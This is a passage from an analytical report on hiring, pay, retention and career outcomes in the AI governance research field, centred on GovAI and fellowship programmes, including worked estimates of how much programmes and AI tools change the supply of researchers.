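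Support staff affect how much researchers get done. GovAI says in its *People Operations Manager* advertisement that when employment runs smoothly, staff can spend their time on its mission instead of administration. The new manager would be among the first team leads in operations. GovAI had already hired or promoted several people to run its administration after it left its host charity in 2024.

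Leadership posts may take longer to fill. GovAI appointed a director of operations in 2024 and another in June 2025, and by 2026 it was looking again. Its *Director of Operations* advertisement offered $155,000 to $190,000 in Washington and had no fixed deadline. GovAI seems to have filled the post, since its team page now lists a head of operations, but three leaders in under three years is high turnover for a department meant to make growth easier.

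After shortages of office space and stipends, a shortage of managers is probably the easiest limit to fix with money, because plenty of people outside AI governance know how to run an office or manage a research project. Hiring them still takes months, and someone has to manage them.

### Pay at AI companies and funders

GovAI pays Research Fellows £84,000 to £103,500 in London and $134,500 to $170,000 in Washington. These salaries are good for a nonprofit, and GovAI may offer more if a candidate would otherwise decline because of pay. An AI company could still offer a researcher far more, although governance staff at these companies probably earn less than the $1 million or more that some technical staff get.

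Other nonprofits compete for the same people. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed the salary for GovAI's head of US policy as $170,000 to $205,000. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington nonprofit, advertised $175,000 to $215,000 for its *Director, AI Policy* role. MATS now has a residency for independent AI safety researchers that pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and can last two years. A senior researcher choosing between managing a team at GovAI and pursuing their own agenda at MATS might earn more at MATS.

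GovAI competes with AI companies and government for senior staff, and its former leaders have gone to both. Dafoe is at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who helped found and lead GovAI, later worked for OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Pay does not explain every such move. Leung also advises the British prime minister, and a researcher may reasonably think they can do more good in that position than at a think tank.

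Funders have started to compete for staff as well. *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* (Sharp, *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, 2 December 2026) describes a new kind of labour market, in which funders with AI wealth and the social impact teams of AI companies want to give away much more money quickly and need staff to do it. Many are looking at people who learned technical and programme skills at nonprofits and global development organisations. They are willing to pay "far more than those organizations ever could", because the same skills are useful in grantmaking.

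Sharp's article is about nonprofits in general and is not evidence that AI governance groups have already lost many people to funders. But these groups are obvious places to recruit, because Coefficient Giving wants grantmakers who know AI policy and the best place to find them is often an organisation it already funds. A research manager can support 20 fellows a year, ten in each of two cohorts. If that manager leaves for a foundation just before a cohort starts and GovAI needs three months to find a replacement, ten fellows go without a manager for their whole fellowship.

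The move may still be worthwhile. A good grantmaker could direct tens of millions of dollars, some of it to new organisations that train many more than 20 people. But several funders could each hire one person from the same small group, leaving it unable to use the grants they want to give it. Sharp's article discusses how these funders could enlarge the pool of talent instead of only drawing on it.

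Groups with more money can raise salaries immediately. Paying each of GovAI's 11 established researchers $100,000 more a year would cost $1.1 million annually, or about 9% of its 2025 spending. That might keep some of them from leaving for a company. But if every think tank did the same, they would mostly be outbidding each other.

Fellowships have raised their pay too. GovAI's Washington stipend rose from $18,000 for the first cohort to $21,000 for winter 2027. IAPS paid ordinary fellows $15,000 and senior fellows $22,000 in 2026, according to a listing at Rutgers University, and offers $18,000 and $24,000 for spring 2027. A programme with around 200 applicants per place does not need higher pay to fill its places, so the increases may be meant to attract people who already have good jobs and would lose money by taking three months off. They may also just be meant to keep up with rents in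 Washington.

### Short contracts and university rules

GovAI typically hires even established researchers on renewable two-year contracts. Research Scholar posts last one year. Of the 11 new scholars in GovAI's report on 2025, three were still on its staff in November 2026, one of them as a Research Fellow. The posts are meant to be temporary, so some turnover is a sign that the scheme works, but it also means that GovAI has to keep training new people to do work that last year's scholars had just learned.

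Short grants may be one cause of short contracts, because a director with money for 18 months cannot safely promise a five-year job. A 25-year-old may not mind, but a civil servant with a pension and two children probably will. So short contracts can make it particularly hard to hire the experienced people groups most need.

Short grants may plausibly explain GovAI's two-year contracts, but GovAI has not given that as its reason. A fixed term also lets an employer test a researcher before making a longer commitment. In its 2024 report, GovAI said that it depended on a fairly small number of donors and wanted more of them to become more resilient. If one large donor left, two-year contracts would limit how much GovAI owed its staff.

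Funders could remove this problem almost at once by making longer grants. A donor would have to set aside $3.3 million to guarantee a third year for all 11 established researchers, at GovAI's average cost of $300,000 per employee. The money might never be needed if other grants arrived as usual. This is a cheaper way to make the jobs more attractive than paying everyone more every year.

University rules may also limit hiring, because a university usually has to approve its centres' posts and salaries. The clearest case is the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024. It reported in its closing statement that Oxford's philosophy faculty had barred it from hiring or raising funds since 2020. Donors therefore could not solve the problem with a larger grant.

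GovAI left Oxford in 2021, during that freeze, though it has not given the freeze as its reason in its recent annual reports. Some groups do grow quickly inside universities, as CSET did at Georgetown. The lesson for a donor is to settle who can approve new posts before giving the money.

### Visas and location

GovAI's Washington fellowship is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States, and GovAI can sponsor American visas for Research Fellows only in exceptional cases. It might therefore be unable to hire an ideal foreign candidate for its US policy team. This limit matters more as GovAI shifts its growth to Washington, because more of its hiring then depends on people who don't need a visa.

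Visa sponsorship is easier in London. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* advertisement offered it along with an £11,000 stipend, and GovAI can also sponsor researchers there. ERA pays for visas in Cambridge. MATS sponsors J-1 visas, which the United States issues for exchange programmes, so American law does not exclude all foreign trainees. With more money, GovAI could pay lawyers to look for similar routes, but it could not change the eligibility rules.

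Location matters even for people with the right passport. GovAI prefers people who work closely on government policy to live in or near the relevant capital, because they learn much of what they need to know in meetings with officials. It moved its British office from Oxford to London in April 2025 to be nearer policymakers and a larger pool of candidates. It is more flexible about where researchers on other subjects live, and gives remote staff about $6,000 a year for an office.

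A group with money can open an office where the candidates are, as GovAI has done in both capitals. Opening an office takes about a year and requires someone to run it. It helps a British lawyer who wants to study the AI Act much more than one who wants to advise Congress.

### Whether there is a real shortage

A general shortage of people would mean too few applicants at every level. If there are many applicants for junior places while senior posts stay empty, the problem is that applicants don't yet have the experience to do the jobs that groups most need to fill.

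GovAI fits the second pattern fairly well. It had more than 200 applications for each fellowship place in 2025, but its search for a head of US policy has been slow. The advertisement for that role had an initial deadline of 6 August 2026 and allowed later applications. In November another GovAI advertisement still referred to when the role "is filled", and almost four months after the deadline the team page listed nobody in it.

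Experienced newcomers do not automatically move into senior posts. Calvin Duff, listed on IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* page, spent a decade in the British Foreign Office before taking a GovAI winter fellowship and then a senior fellowship at IAPS. He may have wanted to use both fellowships to learn about AI. But neither was a permanent research job, and adding up the places at the two organisations counts him twice.

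One vacancy is weak evidence, because someone may have accepted the job and be working out their notice, and four months is not unusual for a senior post at any organisation. GovAI also extended the deadline for its head of hiring from 22 to 29 November, which could mean that it had too few good applicants or only that a few applicants had asked for more time. The EU AI Office's long search for a head of its safety unit is a second example, but low pay and a nationality rule contributed to the delay.

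Employers could settle much of this by publishing what happened to the applicants for each senior post.

| What happened | Likely limit | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Few applicants passed the work test | Experience | Recruiting from other fields, or years of training |
| Several passed but turned down the job | Pay, contract length or location | Mostly money |
| Several passed but could not get a visa | Immigration rules | An office in another country |
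| Several passed but the group hired only one | Posts, or managers for them | Money for salaries, and time to hire managers |

A work test can also be too hard or test the wrong things. Employers could check this by hiring a few people who score just below the usual cutoff and comparing their work after a year with that of people who passed. If the difference were small, the employer's own test would be causing its shortage.

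Claims of a shortage in any AI-related field call for caution. During the Biden administration, CSET examined whether the United States had a large and urgent gap in AI skills, as some had claimed, and found little evidence for one. Any shortage was likely to be in a few highly specialised jobs, such as research scientist. Enough people were training as software developers and data scientists for supply to catch up with demand soon, and CSET found no gap in less technical roles such as project management.

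CSET studied the general AI workforce, not the few hundred people who research AI governance, so its conclusion does not show that GovAI can easily find a head of US policy. The conclusion is more relevant to the support roles. If the wider economy has enough project managers, a think tank that cannot find one should probably search outside the field, offer more money or stop asking for experience in AI policy.

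The economist David Autor pointed out in the same discussion that every hot new field has a scramble for talent, but that most AI tools do not take years to learn, whereas surgeons and nuclear engineers take five to ten years to train. AI governance has some jobs that people can learn quickly and others that take years. Bennett went from philosophy to managing fellows in about a year. A head of US policy, however, needs to understand Congress and the agencies well enough to direct other people's research on them, so GovAI can fill that job soon only by hiring someone who already has the experience.

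## What becomes of people who enter the field

Fellowships add to the supply of experienced researchers only if enough fellows stay in the field. In March 2026, GovAI reported that about 60% of its alumni were in longer-term AI governance roles a year after their fellowship. Most of the others were in graduate school, in temporary jobs or in other fields, including AI safety.

GovAI did not publish which cohorts the 60% figure covers, how many alumni it traced, or how the 60% divides between research, government and companies. If half of that 60% do research, the 81 fellows of 2025 would add about 24 researchers to the field. That would equal 10–16% of the 150 to 250 people who work full-time at independent groups, which is a good result for one programme.

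### What the programmes report

Talos Network trains people for AI policy work in Europe and places some of them in institutions there for six months. According to Talos Network's *Support Talos AI policy placements*, 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, moved into roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. They work at places such as the EU AI Office, the OECD, think tanks and national parliaments. The figure comes from an appeal for donations, which also mentions an alumni network of more than 100 people. If the 83 left out 17 alumni who had no such role, the share would be 58%.

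Horizon reports an even higher figure. Over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which advertises the fellowship to students. This measure suits Horizon's aim of sending fellows into public service, but it includes policy jobs of any kind, and few of them are likely to be research posts.

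The one outside check is *Where do AI safety fellows go*, for which Chris Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including GovAI, ERA, Talos and IAPS. About 80% of the alumni seemed to be working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. Clay extracted the data with AI tools, decided by eye who counted, and warned readers to treat the result as a rough indication. The profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. The missing alumni have probably left the field more often, since people who work elsewhere have less reason to mention a three-month AI fellowship on LinkedIn.

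| Programme | Alumni covered | Reported outcome | Response rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Cohorts not given | About 60% in a longer-term AI governance role after a year | Not published | The programme |
| Talos | 83 people, 2022–2025 | 70% in AI policy and safety roles | Not published | The programme |
| Horizon | Alumni up to mid-2026 | Over 90% in full-time policy and government roles | Not published | The programme |
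| Nine fellowships | 647 current and former fellows | About 80% of alumni in AI safety | Profiles for a third to a half of alumni | An outside researcher |

Other programmes publish names instead of percentages. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 of its more than 200 fellows. Four are at government AI institutes, one is at a funder, and most of the others are at think tanks, research nonprofits and universities. ERA chose whom to list, so the page shows some possible outcomes but not how common they are. IAPS gave a fuller account of its first cohort, in 2024, describing the next steps of all twelve fellows.

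Adding these successes together would count some people more than once. In Clay's data, 24 of 118 GovAI alumni had done another fellowship, 12 of them after GovAI. Claire Dennis, who now works on AI governance at Microsoft, was an ERA fellow in 2023 and then a Research Scholar at GovAI, so a combined total would count her twice.

Less is known about what becomes of people who take courses. BlueDot Impact has advertised that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but it didn't define those roles or give the number of graduates. The 80,000 Hours figures mentioned earlier imply that about 14% of the people reached by BlueDot's courses now work full-time in AI safety. Both percentages could be right if many of those people never finished a course.

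### What would have happened anyway

A programme that accepts fewer than one applicant in 200 chooses people who were likely to do well without it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), by an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, examined 17 of them for evidence on this problem, including ERA, Horizon and MATS. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. GovAI was not among the 17, but it also gives no comparison for its 60% figure.

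Low response rates make it hard to estimate how many alumni work in the field. MATS reported a 46% response rate for one alumni survey. If 80% of the respondents to such a survey worked in the field, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 37%, if none of the non-respondents did, to 91%, if all of them did. MATS (2026) describes the results of a later survey, with 123 respondents, as evidence about the upper bound of its impact, because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

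Even a perfect survey of alumni would not show how many people the programme added to the field. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field bigger only if the person would not have entered it otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the role. Suppose 60 of 100 fellows work in AI governance a year later, and 35 of them would have done so anyway, so the programme brought in the other 25. If employers would have found equally good people for 15 of those 25 jobs, the field has gained ten people.

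The best evidence on the first part of this test comes from outside AI. In *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) studied 2,141 applicants to four American public-service fellowships. They compared fellows with finalists who did not take part, adjusting for differences in their earlier careers. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job. The gap later narrowed but lasted at least eight years.

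However, 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point. A programme that took credit for every alumnus with a government job would therefore be counting many people who would have worked in government without it.

If GovAI's fellowship had the same 30-point effect, about half of the 60% of its alumni in AI governance would have been there anyway. The effect could well be smaller. The fellows in the study worked inside government for a year or two, and some agencies could hire them directly afterwards, whereas most GovAI fellows spend three months on a research project. Horizon is much more like the programmes Linos and colleagues studied.

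Some programmes have asked alumni what they would otherwise have done. In a 2024 survey by MATS, a mostly technical programme, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Combining the two answers makes the effect look more certain than it is. 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field another way.

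Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the program's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety faster, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. MATS found that 10% of alumni thought it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Getting people into the field sooner is useful, but less so than bringing in people who would never have joined. If a fellowship gets someone into the field six months earlier and they stay for ten years, it adds half a year of work rather than ten years.

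In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. According to a staff member's account in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% said that a programme or organisation funded by Coefficient's team was among the four biggest influences on their career. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%. But the team found respondents partly through the organisations it funds, and left out people who had gone through the same programmes and then lost interest. The survey is decent evidence that programmes influence people who stay, but it cannot show how many people each programme adds to the field.

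### How to find out

The programmes could settle much of this with data they already have. Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who just passed the cutoff with those who just missed it, 18 months after the decision. The two groups should be similar, because selectors cannot rank borderline applicants precisely. Someone could look up which of them work full-time in the field, without relying on an alumni survey.

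Cohorts are small, so most programmes would have to pool their data. A simple comparison needs about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share who enter the field. GovAI had 81 fellows in 2025, and many of them were far from the admissions cutoff. But it already has a database of its alumni's careers and thousands of rejected applicants to compare them with, so it could make a good start by combining a few years of data.

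Someone who runs such a programme objected that borderline fellows are not the main reason to run it. In their experience, the best three people in a cohort of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and the proposed study would provide no evidence about those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Studying borderline applicants makes sense if a funder is deciding whether to pay for 20 more places. If the question is whether the programme should exist at all, a lottery among strong applicants would provide better evidence, though it would mean turning away some of the best.

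A fellowship can also help employers even if it adds nobody to the field. An employer can learn more from three months of supervised work than from an interview. This saves employers time, though nobody has yet measured how much. Talos reports that it ranked second as a source of AI policy talent in 80,000 Hours' 2025 survey of hiring needs, which suggests that employers find it useful.

### When leaving research is a loss

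People who leave research are often doing what the programmes intended. Part of GovAI's mission is to reduce shortages of expertise in governments and companies. In 2025 its Research Scholars left for Microsoft, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank) and the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* described Horizon's placements as a way for a movement to influence policy on its own concerns. Horizon's success at placing people is not evidence against that criticism, because whether the placements serve the public depends on the advice fellows give in those jobs.

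A move to an AI company matters more when the researcher's previous job required independence. GovAI's page *Jide Alaga* lists papers on grading AI companies' safety frameworks and on how developers could pause together after discovering dangerous capabilities. Alaga later joined the policy staff of METR, which tests AI models, and is now on Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team. DeepMind gained someone who knows what outsiders expect of a safety framework, but Alaga is less free to give DeepMind a bad grade. In 2025, GovAI was still studying how outsiders could check these frameworks, so the work did not depend on one person.

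Joe Carlsmith's move is harder to judge. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith describes almost seven years at the funder, where he came to lead a team that published research on how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. The team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that sceptics who did not trust Open Philanthropy could show where it was wrong. Carlsmith left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He can now influence a widely used system directly, but outsiders may see less of his reasoning. If he publishes as much about Claude's design as he did about AI risk, the public may lose little.

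The field can clearly gain when a researcher moves to a funder. Catherine Brewer was an ERA fellow and then a GovAI fellow, and after graduating she joined Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed. She now makes AI governance grants there. Grantmakers are scarce enough that one more can make a noticeable difference, and because Brewer was a beginner in research, another fellow could take her place. She found the GovAI fellowship very helpful for meeting people and developing her own views. She thought that having friends in Oxford who already cared about AI safety had sped her up by perhaps six months.

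Other alumni have started organisations. GovAI mentions the Safe AI Forum, which convenes international dialogues on AI safety, and Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests and training environments for AI companies. The forum clearly does AI governance work. Trajectory Labs may be useful to governance researchers, but most of its staff would not count as researchers by the definition used here.

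The field loses the most when people who supervise others leave. A fellow who goes to a ministry after three months has used about 24 hours of a supervisor's time. In the supervision model above, losing one supervisor at the start could mean almost nine fewer new researchers over a decade. GovAI has kept some of the people it trained, giving three former Research Scholars longer-term posts in 2025. One of them, John Halstead, now leads its threat modelling team. He had already run research teams, which helps explain how quickly he was ready to lead one.

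No employer in the field seems to publish how many researchers leave each year, where they go and how senior they were. Without this information, nobody can tell whether people like Alaga are typical.

### Whether AI now does junior researchers' work

Junior researchers have traditionally reviewed literature, collected data and written first drafts. AI systems now do parts of all three. Thomas-Walters used AI to search for and extract the 17 programmes' results, then checked every figure against the original page. A few years ago, the search might have taken a research assistant a week or two.

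For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS used a language model to screen about 2,200 applications and then to score the ones that passed, using written criteria. Mentors ranked the roughly 600 applicants who reached the final stage. Although MATS has policy and technical governance tracks, this use of AI was administrative work rather than governance research.

The best experimental evidence on how AI tools might affect governance researchers' productivity comes from law. In a randomised trial involving GovAI researchers, AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the legal tasks tested. If those gains all came from speed, a ten-hour task would take about 4 to 7.5 hours. A junior governance researcher who compares two countries' liability rules does similar work, and models have improved considerably since the trial. But legal tasks usually start with a clear question, and much of the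 difficulty in governance research is finding a clear question to ask.

Evidence about engineering is more discouraging for beginners. In late 2025, some teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research that how they worked had "completely changed" in three years. Senior engineers got more out of AI tools because they could recognise badly designed code, while juniors often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer junior staff for technical tasks within two to five years.

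That forecast doesn't apply directly to governance, where the same interviewees mainly described a lack of government experience. An AI system can summarise a committee's published reports in minutes, but it has no contacts on the committee's staff to ask which amendment the chair will accept, and newcomers usually don't either. So AI may reduce the value of a newcomer who mainly summarises documents without reducing the value of one who has worked in Congress.

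GovAI planned for 18 to 20 Research Scholars in 2026, up from 15, and now takes more than 100 fellows a year. These are training places, so they do not show that employers want as many juniors as before. There does not yet seem to be a study of whether governance groups have cut junior jobs because of AI.

The effect on demand for newcomers depends partly on whose time AI saves. If supervisors' time is the limit, the number of newcomers one supervisor can keep busy is

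(supervision hours a year ÷ supervision hours per paper) × (newcomer hours per paper ÷ 1,750),

where 1,750 is a year's working hours. Assume, as in the earlier calculation, that a supervisor has 350 hours a year for this and spends 24 on each paper. Assume also that a newcomer needs 480 hours to write one.

| What AI saves (assumed) | Papers a year per supervisor | Newcomers per supervisor |
|---|---|---|
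| Nothing | 15 | 4.0 |
| A third of the newcomer's time | 15 | 2.7 |
| A third of the newcomer's time and half of the supervisor's | 29 | 5.3 |

In the second row, newcomers work faster but the supervisor can still read only about 15 papers' worth of drafts, so the group needs fewer people. In the third row, AI also catches weak arguments and missing sources before the supervisor sees a draft, so the group can use more newcomers than before. The engineers' experience suggests another possibility, in which newcomers produce plausible drafts so quickly that checking them takes more of the supervisor's time. If each paper took 36 hours to supervise and newcomers still saved a third of their time, a supervisor could keep only 1.8 newcomers busy.

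### Two entrants compared

A newcomer's value also depends on what they do. Suppose Anna gets a junior research post at a think tank that had several good applicants, while Marco studies how an outsider could check what an AI company can see and keep when a hospital uses its models. Suppose also that nobody else is doing Marco's research yet and a donor is willing to pay him. GovAI would like someone to start an organisation that does such checks.

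Every number in the next table is an assumption. A value of 1 means a year of competent research on an established topic.

| Assumption | Anna | Marco |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year's work if it succeeds | 1 | 4 |
| Chance that it succeeds | 90% | 25% |
| Chance that someone else would have done the job | 85% | 10% |
| Expected value of that person's work | 0.8 | Same as Marco's |
| Cost of the extra supervision | 0.02 | 0.2 |

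Anna's extra supervision costs almost nothing because the think tank would probably have had to supervise somebody anyway. Her contribution is

0.9 × 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.20.

If the runner-up has a 30% chance of doing equally good governance work that would not otherwise have happened, that adds 0.85 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.20 and doubles Anna's total contribution to 0.40.

Marco's contribution is

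0.25 × 4 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70.

On these assumptions, Marco adds more than Anna even though he will probably fail, and this holds as long as his chance of success is above about 17%. But if he were a beginner who had never turned a vague problem into a research question, his chance might be 5%. With the same supervision, he would then add −0.02, and Anna's job would be the better choice.

If the donor would otherwise have spent the money for Marco's salary on another think-tank post that added 0.5, Marco's net contribution falls from 0.70 to 0.20. The comparison also covers only one year, and Anna may add far more in her sixth year than in her first if she turns out to be good at supervising.

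Marco could get a better idea of his chance of success within a month or two by writing a short audit plan, showing it to a hospital's security staff and an AI company, and asking what would stop them from using it.
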